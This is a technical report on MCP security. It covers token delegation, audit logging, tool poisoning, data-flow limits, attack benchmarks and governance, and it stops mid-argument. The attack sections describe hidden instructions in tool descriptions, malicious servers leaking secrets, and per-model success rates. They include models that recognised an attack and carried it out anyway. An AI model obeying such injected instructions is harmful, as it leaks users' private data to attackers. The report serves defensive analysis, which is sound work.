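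It is unclear how many live MCP services use either method. The current specification lets authorization servers require attestation but doesn't oblige them to. Notes from a 2025 meeting about Keycloak, an open-source identity server, mention proposed code for attestation and link to a sample that registers an MCP client with a software statement (Keycloak OAuth SIG, 2025). Both are signs of development rather than regular use. Enterprise-Managed Authorization is already in use, but it too gives weaker evidence about installed programs that can't keep a secret.

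### A token that identifies Ana and her agent

A tool server that can identify the editor may still be unable to tell whether Ana or an agent made a request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard that predates MCP, provides a way to record both. It distinguishes delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while acting for Ana, from impersonation, in which a service can't tell the agent from her. Impersonation in this standard is an arrangement that an authorization server permits, not an attack.

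Suppose Ana's employer runs the bug tracker, a code service and one authorization server for both. Ana asks an agent to sort the day's bug reports. The agent's software sends the authorization server two tokens, one that identifies Ana and one that identifies the agent. Ana's token can include a field that lists who may act for her. If the request is allowed, the authorization server issues a new token, which decodes to:

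```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://bugs.example.com/mcp",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" },
  "scope": "issues:write",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies Ana, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent. The tracker can now let Ana delete reports but refuse the same request from her agent. If the agent's software had sent only Ana's token, the new token would have had no `act` field, and the tracker would have treated the agent as Ana.

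Now the tracker needs to look up a code change that a report mentions. MCP forbids it to forward the token it received, so it goes back to the authorization server. It presents that token along with one that identifies the tracker itself, and receives:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://bugs.example.com",
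    "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "code:read",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, the tracker, and the inner one identifies the agent as an earlier actor. The code service can log the whole chain, but the standard requires it to base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. A rule at the code service that refuses requests from `triage-agent` therefore wouldn't apply, because the agent is no longer the current actor. The employer would have to apply that rule at the exchange, where the agent is still the current actor in the token that the tracker presents.

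Kumar and colleagues use this method in their gateway. An agent exchanges a token that identifies the user for one that identifies both the user and the agent, and the company's sign-in system adds the agent's name. The identity team had to turn on token exchange, which it had never needed before. The most common configuration mistake is setting the check on the first token to expect the gateway as the audience instead of the agent's application. Kumar and colleagues say that each further agent automatically adds one level to the chain.

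That is easier inside one company, where one system issues all the tokens, than between companies. If the code service belonged to another company, that company's authorization server would have to issue the second token and decide whether to trust the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says existing standards lack a consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says token exchange also has no shared rules for preserving and checking a chain. The draft proposes six ways to do so, depending partly on how much of the chain each service should be able to read.

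A delegation token also depends on the client application using it correctly. If Ana's editor holds both her ordinary token and the agent's delegated one, a faulty editor could send the agent's calls with Ana's token, and the tracker couldn't detect this. The employer could prevent this by running the agent separately from the editor and never giving the agent Ana's ordinary token.

### The same calls with a shared credential

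With a shared service credential, the tracker would receive something like this instead:

```
{ "sub": "bug-tracker-service", "scope": "issues:write" }
```

As with any shared key, the tracker couldn't distinguish Ana's editor, chat app and agent from one another or from Ben's applications, so the tracker itself couldn't enforce rules about individual people or applications. Nwodo and Garg call using a shared account the most corrosive mistake a company can make, because it makes every other control unenforceable. That goes too far, since a company can still give the shared account narrow permissions or have a gateway check each caller first.

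Aptible's *MCP's new enterprise auth solves the easy problem* (2026) describes a simpler alternative to delegation tokens. Aptible, which is developing a gateway product, gives each agent its own credential. Agents can reach only servers set up for shared use and can't use staff members' personal credentials. The log can then show whether a person or an agent made a call. But an agent restricted this way can't work in Ana's own mailbox, so delegation would be more useful there.

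### Identity on every request

Before the July 2026 revision removed sessions, a server could use the session identifier to look up the application's name, and some also used it to remember the user and their permissions. Now the server has to identify the caller from each request or from a durable record that the request points to.

A tool server can't rely on an open connection to identify a client, because several clients may share it. Suppose a local proxy sends requests from both Ana's editor and her chat app over one connection. If the bug tracker identified the editor from its first request and treated every later request as the editor's, it would give the chat app the editor's permissions. Draft text for the Model Context Protocol specification therefore forbids servers from inferring a client's identity from earlier requests on the same connection.

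Sending the application's name with every request doesn't make it more reliable, because an application can send the same false name each time. The server needs to check the access token on every request, and the token needs to identify every party the company's rules depend on. If the proxy uses a single token for both applications, the tracker can't tell them apart, however carefully it checks.

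Since July, a server must specify whether other services may cache its list of tools and share it between users. If the tracker shows `delete_issue` only to certain callers but marks the list as public, a gateway could store Ana's list and send it to Ben. The tracker should still refuse Ben's call, but he would learn about tools he isn't supposed to see.

### Traces and audit records

Sessions also made it easy for investigators to group calls. The July revision documents a replacement, a trace identifier in the metadata of each request. If the editor, the gateway, the tracker and the code service all pass it on, an engineer can find every step of one task and see how long each took.

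A trace links events, but it doesn't establish who was responsible for them. The identifier is not a credential, and any program could copy one. Companies also tend to keep traces for only a short time and to record only a sample of them. An audit record is a lasting account of who did what and under which permission. For a deletion that the tracker refused, it might contain:

```
{
  "trace": "4bf92f3577b34da6",
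  "user": "ana-4821",
  "client": "https://editor.example.com/oauth/client.json",
  "agent": "triage-agent",
  "tool": "delete_issue",
  "arguments": { "issue": 412 },
  "decision": "refused",
  "rule": "agents may not delete issues"
}
```

The trace identifier lets an investigator match this record with records from other services. Nwodo and Garg recommend recording the full chain of identities, the arguments with sensitive parts removed, the decision, the rule behind it, the data affected, and the result. They warn against reducing the chain to a single name, because the company made its decision about the whole chain.

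One of Aptible's agents, for example, began marking the wrong customer accounts as promising sales leads. The log of tool calls showed that this happened because the agent was searching for accounts by first name instead of email address. Staff corrected the agent's instructions, then used the same log to find and reverse each wrong change. A list of sign-ins would have shown only that the agent had access.

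Aptible logs the caller, the tool, the full arguments, the network address and the time of each call. It writes the entry before the call runs, so even a failed call leaves one. But that entry can't show whether the call succeeded, so a company needs a second entry for the result.

An audit record is also only as accurate as the identities it copies. If a malicious program obtained a token in the editor's name, the record would attribute that program's calls to the editor.

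### What information reaches each party

The table summarises what each party can normally find out about a call. "Device" means an operating system feature such as the Windows registry, and its row applies only to connections that go through that feature.

| Party | Person | Client application | Agent | Arguments | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client application | Yes, if the user signs in | Itself | Those it runs | Yes, for its own calls | Yes, its own |
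| Tool server | If the credential identifies them | If the credential identifies it | If the token has an actor field | Yes | No |
| Identity provider | Yes | Only if the application requests access through it | Only if the company registers agents separately | No | No |
| Gateway | If the user signs in to it | If each application has its own credential | If the agent has its own credential or an actor field | Yes, if it reads the request body | Normally no |
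| Device | The account on the computer | The program that starts the connection | Usually not, if several run in one program | Yes, if it carries the messages | Normally no |

The client application has the most information, but its own identity is in question. A malicious program could report any user, agent or conversation. The tool server and the gateway have reliable information about the arguments because they receive the request, but they depend on credentials for everything about the caller. To decide whether this agent may delete this report for Ana, a company has to combine information from at least two of these parties.

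### When client identity is reliable enough for a policy

The evidence a company needs about which client is calling depends on what the rule is meant to stop. The client identifier in a token is probably enough to keep Ana's genuine chat app from writing bug reports, because ordinary applications don't use another application's identifier, but it is poor protection against malicious software on her laptop. The company could therefore use the identifier to keep settings consistent, and deny every application on the laptop any permission that would be too risky for an impostor to have.

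Passing the protocol's tests wouldn't be enough to justify a stronger rule. For example, an application that uses dynamic registration must declare whether it is a website or an installed program. According to *Conformance Coverage*, a list of which requirements the automatic tests cover, the tests can check that the declaration is present and has a valid value. They have no independent way to find out what kind of application they are testing, so they can't check whether the declaration is true.

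Direct attempts at impersonation would be more convincing. Testers could install a harmless imitation of the editor next to the real one and count how often an authorization server gives it a token in the editor's name. They could also copy a token from the editor into another program and see whether the tool server still accepts it. To test delegation, they could send calls through two services, some made by a person and some by an agent, and check whether the audit records correctly show who made each call.

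If 300 independent attempts all failed, the success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1%, since a true rate of 1% would produce no successes in 300 attempts only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But an attacker can choose a method the testers didn't try and repeat a successful method on every laptop. The company should therefore test stolen tokens and all three levels of impersonation on each operating system that staff use, and repeat the tests after major updates.

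## Does controlling access prevent misuse of permitted tools?

Even if the bug tracker can verify that a request came from Ana's own editor, Ana may never have wanted that request made. A model can misread her instructions, or follow hidden instructions in a web page, and then call a tool she has permission to use.

People disagree about how much danger remains once access is controlled. Some hold that approved servers, narrow permissions and reliable identity remove most of it. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), Microsoft has taken roughly this position. It rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report about tool definitions that change in AutoGen, its software for building agents, because an attacker would already have to control a tool server, and AutoGen's documentation describes those servers as trusted. On this reasoning, the main task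 is to connect only trustworthy servers.

Others reply that a misled model can do harm with tools from honest servers. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for a sequence of tool calls that breaks a company's rules even though each call passes its own check. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) counts the helpful agent as a possible adversary, because it can leak data while making valid calls and following the available policies.

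Both sides want access control. They differ over what an organisation still needs once it has it.

### A permitted read and a permitted email

Jiang and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. Clara, who works in human resources, asks an agent to summarise the company's pay and email the result to a group of managers.

1. The agent reads the salary spreadsheet, which Clara may read.
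2. It fetches industry pay figures from a public website.
3. It writes a summary that combines the two.
4. It emails the summary to the managers' list, which Clara may write to.

Some of the managers are not allowed to see salary data, but every access check passes because the servers are approved, the tokens are valid and Clara has both permissions. If the website had contained a hidden instruction to add an outside address, only one argument in the calls would have been different.

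The obvious fixes are all incomplete. Blocking the agent from sending email would also block Clara's harmless messages. Allowing only internal addresses would stop the outside attacker but not the original leak. The employer could let the agent draft emails for Clara to send, which preserves most of the useful work but relies on her to notice the problem.

Giving the agent read-only access in most places doesn't remove the danger either. Gaire and colleagues describe attacks in which text that an agent has permission only to read leads it to call a different tool that writes.

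### Checks on where a tool comes from

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes signed and versioned tool definitions. The provider signs each tool's name, description, arguments, version and required permissions. The client application checks the signature and stores a fingerprint of the definition. If the definition later changes, the application asks the user to approve it again.

An attacker who runs the server can also sign a new tool description, so the user still has to read it and notice the problem. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean a malicious tool that impersonates a trusted one. Signatures prevent this impersonation as long as the provider's key is safe, but they don't show whether a description is honest. Their paper comes with sample code but reports no attack tests.

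Attested admission applies a similar check to the whole server. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a version that his company, Enclawed, includes in its agent software. The server publishes a signed statement giving the sensitivity level of the data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the client application checks that it trusts the signer, that the signer may vouch for that level, and that the level is high enough for the task. It then allows only the tools on a fixed list for that server.

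In Metere's tests, a language model produced 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list and 14,378 forged statements, and the software refused them all. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the software accepts only exact names and valid signatures, so any success would have meant a programming error. Metere also says that the method doesn't inspect the data or stop an admitted server from misusing its permitted tools. Clara's email would pass if the mail server were cleared for salary data.

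Errico and colleagues explain that MCP's official registry checks only that publishers control a code repository or web domain, and does not review their code. They cite an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every message to attackers. An organisation with a private registry, its own list of reviewed servers, might have caught this in review or could have refused unofficial servers altogether. One of the paper's three authors works for MintMCP, which sells related services, but the Postmark case is a real attack through a tool that users had permitted.

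In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a data leak that these checks miss. They built a validly signed tool that uses an outside service to read text from scanned documents. Company policy let the tool send invoices to that service, but not salary data. Hidden code in the tool kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and added it to the next invoice request.

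The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and network addresses a tool can reach. With network controls on, it blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial. It missed the hidden salary data in every trial of all seven configurations. In a larger set of 91 malicious variants, a list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own machine, but none of the 20 that used a permitted destination.

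One alternative runs each call in disposable copies of the tool, each holding only the data that its destination may receive. Its developers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, whereas the defences they compared it with leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. But this works only where the user or employer runs the tool, so it can't protect data sent to another company's remote server.

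### Checks on actions and data

Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine, which decides whether to allow each call based on the tool's identity, the action, the target and the circumstances. An employer could let an agent email one colleague but not a list, or delete one bug report but not a hundred. The proposal would also restrict the order in which an agent can use tools. Such a rule could block email after the agent has opened the salary file, but it would also block the lunch invitation that Clara sends next.

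Limits on data movement apply to the data instead. *Flowsh* (2026) gives the basic rule that data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. If Ana, Ben and Clara may read one file, and Ben, Clara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Clara may read a text based on both.

Jiang and colleagues' program, ChainCaps, applies a similar rule to destinations. It is a proxy that gives every piece of data a budget, the set of places where it may still go. In Clara's case the budgets would be:

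```
Salary spreadsheet:    {show to Clara}
Industry pay figures:  {show to Clara, send by email}
Summary of both:       {show to Clara}
Email needs:           {send by email}   -> blocked
```

The summary's budget is the intersection of the budgets of its sources, meaning the destinations they have in common. More generally, if a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, then:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

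Here B is a budget, and Pass(t) is a further limit that the administrator sets for the tool. An intersection can remove destinations but not add them, so however many tools the agent uses, the summary can't gain a destination that the spreadsheet lacked unless someone issues a one-time exception. This guarantee assumes that the administrator has set the budgets correctly and that all the data passes through the proxy.

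The proxy can't determine which parts of a conversation influenced an email, so it assumes that all of them did. It would therefore block Clara's lunch invitation too if she sent it in the same session. Clearing the record between tasks cut wrongly blocked work from 45% to 20% in a set of hard cases. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, describes newer systems that respond to a block by looking for a permitted way to finish the task.

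### Which defences cover all of a user's clients

| Defence | Where the check runs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed tool definitions | Client application | Only applications that support them |
| Attested admission | Client application | Only applications that support it |
| Private registry | Registry, plus a control that blocks other servers | Applications that can't load unlisted servers |
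| Disposable copies of a tool | Machine that runs the tool server | Applications that use that server |
| Policy on single actions | Client application, tool server or gateway | One application, one server's callers, or everyone behind the gateway |
| Limits on data movement | Proxy or gateway | Applications that send all their calls through it |

For the employee with four client applications, signed tool definitions in the code editor don't protect the chat app. Metere says his own method likewise protects only one vendor's software until other vendors agree on a common format.

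A shared proxy can also lose track of data that moves between applications. Suppose the chat app has permission to write salary figures into a restricted bug report, and the code editor later reads the report. Under ChainCaps's rule for new data, the figures would receive the bug tracker's budget instead of the spreadsheet's, so the original limit would no longer apply. To prevent this, the proxy or the tracker would have to store the limit with the report. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions one system, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

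### The OWASP mapping

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, has published a list of ten for MCP. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, assign each risk to the part of the system that can best address its cause. They also rate how far a developer can trust the available control, using four questions:

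1. Can an automated test prove that the control works?
2. Can someone bypass it without exploiting a bug?
3. Does it work predictably inside the server but fail against threats from outside?
4. Can encoding, new phrasing or the model's unpredictability defeat it?

Confidence in a control is high if it passes the test and can't be bypassed, medium if it fails only against outside threats, and low if clever wording can defeat it.

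| Tier | Risks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Exposed tokens and secrets; expanding permissions; weak authentication | High |
| Tool server | Tampered software components; command injection | Medium |
| Gateway | Missing logs; unapproved servers | Medium |
| Protocol | Tool poisoning; subverted intent; injected or overshared context | Low |

Five risks therefore belong to the server, two to the gateway and three to the protocol. Confidence is high for identity and permissions but low for the three risks that involve a misled model. Krakauer and Schaad blame MCP's design, which puts data and instructions into the same text for the model to interpret.

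They tested the mapping on one company's file transfer server, in a project they took part in. The server reliably rejected expired tokens. An attempt to label untrusted text failed because MCP has no way to carry such labels. The team also left out a feature to hide sensitive fields, because users needed those fields for their work.

This supports the general pattern, but one case can't establish the ratings, and the researchers didn't measure how often attacks got past each control. They say that anyone who applies the questions will reach the same tiers. That seems too strong, because tampered components and missing logs receive the same answers, yet one belongs to the server and the other to the gateway. The mapping also counts kinds of risk rather than the harm they cause. Because it takes the server developer's perspective, it leaves out defences in the client application, so other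 software may still be able to reduce a "protocol" risk.

### Attack tests on 2026 models

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli gave 18 models harmless tasks and access to two tool servers. One server was legitimate and offered tools for files and web requests. The other was malicious and was designed to make the model leak a planted secret, in most scenarios through instructions hidden in a tool's description. The researchers ran 45 scenarios in 12 set-ups, 11 of which used frameworks for building agents.

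Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. The success rate was 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for its Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The framework mattered much less, as nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions.

Those rates use a broad definition of success. The secret reached the researchers' collection server in only 12% of the successful attacks. In most of the others, the model called a tool with the attacker's address or opened the secret file, but no data left the test machine. Some of those calls went to the attacker's own tools, which only recorded the calls, so the 12% may understate the danger.

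The lowest rates may also be too optimistic. The scenarios came from published techniques that may have been in the models' training data, and a real attacker could adapt. If a content filter's refusals counted as successful attacks, Claude Fable 5's rate would rise to 13.5%. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the attack but carried it out anyway.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks, with 25 types, on nine models. Attack success rates ranged from 44.3% against Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% against Grok 4.3. The rate against GPT-5.5 was 67.5%, far above the 12.4% in the other study, because the tests include different attacks. Some *COPEX* attacks don't depend on the model. An attack that redirected the connection to another address succeeded every time against every model. A second model that scanned the user's request,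 the tool descriptions and the tool results cut average success from 80.6% to 41.2% on eight attack types, but had no effect on the redirection attack.

It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. The earlier benchmark MCPTox used 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), it found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, Anthropic's newer models resisted better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested tools offered by web pages, found that newer models resisted several kinds of misleading description better, but attacks on how pages register their tools still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

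A small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) gives the most direct support for access control. Hidden instructions in tool results succeeded in 14.8% of runs when the agent had the full set of tools and in none when it had about 2.4 tools on average, mainly because the tools the attacker needed were usually missing. But a language model chose those few tools, and it could also be misled. When a malicious tool's description contained an instruction to select that tool for every task, the model selected it for all 39 tasks.

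Only Jiang and colleagues measured both attacks and useful work in full. They ran 56 harmful tasks and 26 ordinary ones on five models, three times each.

| Test | Attack success without the defence | With the defence | Cost to useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli, 18 models | 0.4–49.7% | A description scanner would reject 20 of 45 scenarios | Scanner flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions; task completion not measured |
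| Birhan and colleagues, four models with scanning | 70–87.5% | 30–50% | Not measured |
| Jiang and colleagues, five models | 25.2–67.8% | 0–4.8% | 96–100% of ordinary tasks completed |

Jiang and colleagues' result depends on good policies. In a separate comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack and let all the ordinary work through when experts wrote the policies. With naive policies, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and let only half of the ordinary work finish. The researchers also designed the tasks around the failure that ChainCaps addresses. The attacks that still succeeded mostly moved data through scripts or shell commands, outside the proxy's control.

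### How far access control goes

Access control prevents harm that requires a permission the agent doesn't have. Identity checks can keep out strangers and servers that imitate trusted servers. In *COPEX*, look-alike servers succeeded in 94.8% of trials, and servers returned more data than the task required in 92.6%. A list of approved servers addresses the look-alikes, and narrower permissions address the excess data.

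Access control only limits the damage from a poisoned description or document. If an agent can read from six servers and write to all of them, it can carry data along 6 × 5 = 30 routes between servers. If it can write to only two, 2 × 5 = 10 routes remain, and an attacker may need only one of them.

Access control doesn't prevent harm that comes from the purpose or content of a permitted call, as in Clara's email and the signed tool that hid salary data in an invoice request. It also doesn't stop a model that is allowed to delete bug reports from deleting the wrong one. Policies on arguments can stop some of these calls, and limits on data movement can stop more of the leaks, but neither can ensure that the model deletes the report Clara meant.

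Access control probably removes most of the risk from outsiders and excessive permissions, but probably not the risk from agents that handle private data, read text from strangers and can send messages. For those agents, a company also needs limits on actions and data.

### A test with several clients

None of these tests had several client applications share the same tool servers. The closest test is probably MCPHunt, which *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) describes as a test of data crossing between servers within an agent.

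A tool shared between applications can defeat a sensible limit on what each application can access. Errico and colleagues explain that data theft of this kind requires private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. An employer might therefore give no application all three. Suppose the chat app can read web pages, send outside messages and use the bug tracker, while the code editor can use only private code and the tracker. Instructions hidden in a web page could still reach the editor through a bug report. The editor could then add a password from the private code as a comment, and the chat app could read the comment and send the password to the attacker.

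A test that could settle the dispute would connect four client applications to the same six servers, fill them with marked secrets, and compare these set-ups:

| Set-up | Controls |
|---|---|
| Broad access | Every application can use every tool |
| Access control | Approved servers, narrow permissions, signed definitions and a verified identity for each application |
| Action rules | Access control, plus limits on single actions and arguments |
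| Data limits | Access control, plus restrictions that stay with data as it moves between applications |

Some attacks should need a forbidden tool, some should use only permitted tools in one application, and some should pass through two applications. Attackers should be able to adapt to each set-up. The testers should also run ordinary tasks, some of them like Clara's, and count leaks, completed tasks and approval prompts. To separate the effect of the controls from a model's own refusals, they could send the same harmful calls without a model, as *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) does for a single system.

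Extra limits would add little if the access control set-up stopped nearly all the attacks that use permitted tools, including those across two applications, and most ordinary work still succeeded. If those attacks kept succeeding until the testers added action rules or data limits, access control would not be enough. Ordinary administrators should write the policies for every set-up, because the comparison of expert and naive policies for ChainCaps suggests that policies written by researchers would make the defences look better than they are.

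## Can the protocol's own rules make every client and server comply?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification can make a security check compulsory, but the developers of each client application and tool server decide whether to build it. Access control relies on many of these checks, so its strength depends partly on how many developers comply.

### Who governs MCP

Anthropic initially ran MCP as its own open-source project. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the project adopted formal governance rules in July 2025, along with a procedure that lets anyone propose a change.

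On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Willison's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists all eight as founding "platinum" members, a level that costs $350,000.

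The foundation's board sets the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. MCP's maintainers kept control of the protocol itself, and Model Context Protocol (2025) promised that the Linux Foundation would not dictate the protocol's technical direction.

The Model Context Protocol's governance rules define three ranks of maintainer. Ordinary maintainers look after one area, such as a software kit. Six core maintainers steer the specification and can overrule ordinary maintainers by majority vote. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Each change needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation entity that houses the project.

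Individuals hold the seats, but companies still have influence through their staff. For example, Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services and Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft are core maintainers. None of these powers extends to the products that use the protocol.

### How a proposal becomes part of the standard

Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* sets out the procedure for a Specification Enhancement Proposal:

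1. A working group on the subject agrees to sponsor the proposal. Without a sponsor, it goes dormant after 180 days.
2. The author builds a working prototype.
3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments.
4. If they accept it, the author writes the specification text and finishes a reference implementation. Someone also writes an automatic test for any new behaviour that other programs can observe.
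5. The sponsor checks these pieces and marks the proposal final.

The time a proposal takes to reach a published version varies. The proposal to make MCP stateless, which dates from June 2025, took 13 months, while the one on the issuer check took four.

A proposal can become final before any official software development kit supports it. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers announced they would publish a new version every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027. If a kit is late, they will document the gap and publish the specification anyway. A security rule may therefore become part of the specification before many developers have an easy way to follow it.

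### Authorization rules from 2024 to 2026

The first version of MCP did not require authentication, which suited a protocol for tools on the user's own computer. The table combines the history from Zhou and colleagues with the changes of July 2026.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No compulsory authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth becomes the framework for remote servers, and client applications must use PKCE |
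| June 2025 | Tool servers say which authorization server they use, and must reject tokens meant for another server |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents become the preferred way to register an application |
| July 2026 | Applications must compare the issuer and keep credentials tied to the authorization server that issued them; dynamic registration becomes deprecated |

These rules apply only to developers who use authorization, which is still optional. Each new version of MCP also leaves the older ones valid. A tool server built in April 2025 can still comply with the March 2025 version even if it accepts tokens meant for other servers.

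### Optional extensions

An extension adds a feature outside the core specification and has its own maintainers and version numbers. A client application and a tool server each list the extensions they support, and they use only those on both lists. Jones points out that the connection can still work if one side lacks an extension. This lets developers try new ideas without breaking older products, but it also means that a client and server can usually still connect when a protection is missing.

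The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension has reached the "stable" stage, a label that describes the specification rather than how many products support it. According to Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes*, which reproduces the project's announcements, the maintainers are also working on extensions that would tie an access token to the client that requested it and let cloud agents sign in under their own identity. Both could help Ana's employer. The first would prevent a thief from using a stolen token in another program, and the second would let the bug tracker recognise an agent. But the tracker would get the full benefit only if it refused every application without the extensions.

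### What a perfect test score leaves out

Since 2026, a proposal that changes observable behaviour has needed a conformance test before it can become final. Its sponsor must match every "must" and "should" in the proposal to a test or give a reason for leaving it out. If a developer and the people who run the tests disagree about what the specification means, the Model Context Protocol's testing rules allow either to ask the core maintainers for a ruling.

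The maintainers use the tests to grade official software kits. A kit in the top tier must pass all the tests, support each new version by its release date and fix critical bugs within seven days. By the end of October 2026, the kits for TypeScript, Python, C#, Go, Rust and Ruby had reached this tier. Grading the kits is probably the maintainers' most effective method, because a check built into a popular kit reaches every developer who installs the update.

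However, a kit can pass every test and still omit compulsory checks. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript kits with the November 2025 specification. They used a program to check the kits' code against the specification's data formats and a language model to look for missing rules of behaviour, then tried to reproduce each suspected gap. Both kits passed all 42 applicable official tests, yet the researchers confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit, which the kits' developers also reproduced.

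The official tests missed these gaps because they mainly send valid messages, while many of the gaps appear only when a program sends an invalid one. Most of the 32 gaps were minor, and 21 concerned the format of web addresses or encoded data. But in one, the TypeScript kit failed to enforce a compulsory authorization rule. Sun and colleagues withheld the details until the developers could fix it, so it is unclear how serious this gap is.

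The researchers also sent malformed data to 32 public tool servers built in TypeScript. All 32 accepted invalid web addresses in the opening handshake, which suggests that developers rarely add checks that their kit lacks. But of the 21 servers that handled requests for data, 15 rejected an invalid address in such a request.

The grades also apply only to the kits. A developer can write an application without a kit, keep using an old release, or turn off a check.

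### Twelve months between deprecation and removal

Deprecating a feature means marking it for removal while it continues to work. Under a policy adopted in 2026, a feature must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the version that deprecates it, or at least 90 days if a security problem makes removal urgent. The maintainers deprecated dynamic registration on 28 July 2026, so they can't normally remove it before 28 July 2027. On the new schedule, the first regular version without it could appear on 28 September 2027.

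Removal would also need a separate proposal, and the Model Context Protocol's register shows that no feature has yet gone through the whole process. The maintainers did remove the handshake and sessions in July 2026, but without deprecating them first, as the software company Zuplo notes.

Removing a feature from the specification doesn't remove it from products. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page about the Python kit, explains that the kit still implements everything the July version deprecates, with a warning to developers. The notice period gives companies time to adapt, but at a maintainers' meeting in New York, large companies called supporting old versions indefinitely "corrosive tech debt", according to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for the policy.

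### An old editor and a new server

Suppose Ana's code editor was built for the November 2025 version and has no issuer check, while the bug tracker and its authorization server follow the July 2026 version. If Ana adds an attacker's tool server to the editor, the attack the issuer check was meant to stop still works. After she consents, the tracker's authorization server includes its issuer with the authorization code, as the July version recommends. The editor ignores the issuer and sends the code and its PKCE secret to the attacker, who can exchange them for an access token.

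The tracker's operator followed the new version, but the protection went unused because only the editor can make the comparison. Refusing older versions of MCP at the tracker wouldn't solve this, because the editor never contacts the tracker's tool server during the attack, and the attacker can send the stolen token in a request that follows the newest version.

The editor's developer could add the check without adopting the rest of the July version. The tracker's operator normally couldn't tell from a sign-in request whether the developer had added the check.

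### The NSA's criticism

The US National Security Agency (NSA) argued in its May 2026 guidance that MCP's rapid spread had "outpaced the development of its security model". It compared MCP to early web protocols, whose loose designs gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocols safely. The NSA found that MCP left access control, token lifetimes, approval of changes and detailed logging largely to implementers. It also noted that MCP relies on the encrypted connection to protect messages and has no signatures of its own. It concluded that MCP's security depended on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

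The July revision addressed some of this. It removed sessions, so a caller's identity is no longer tied to an MCP session identifier. It also has guidance on refresh tokens, stricter rules about which authorization server may receive which credentials, and a standard way to pass on trace identifiers. The new conformance rule should reduce ambiguity in future features.

Other criticisms still apply. Authorization is optional, and a trace is not an audit record. A client application still decides whether to ask the user again when a tool server changes. The maintainers' summary of the revision doesn't mention signed messages. Signatures would matter mainly when a gateway or proxy handles messages on the way, because the encrypted connection already protects messages between two programs.

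The maintainers had most of the relevant proposals before the NSA published its guidance, including the one on refresh tokens in February and the one on the issuer in March, so the revision was not simply a response to the agency.

### Which rules another party can enforce

The maintainers accept part of the criticism. MCP's documentation, as quoted by the NSA, states that the protocol itself "cannot enforce these security principles," which include user consent and the safe use of tools.

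It is hard to see how the protocol's own rules could make every client obtain the user's consent. The maintainers could require every tool call to include a field confirming the user's approval, but a careless application could fill it in every time without asking anyone, and the tool server would have no way to detect this.

But the argument doesn't apply to every rule. A protocol rule can be effective if the other party can detect a violation and refuse to continue:

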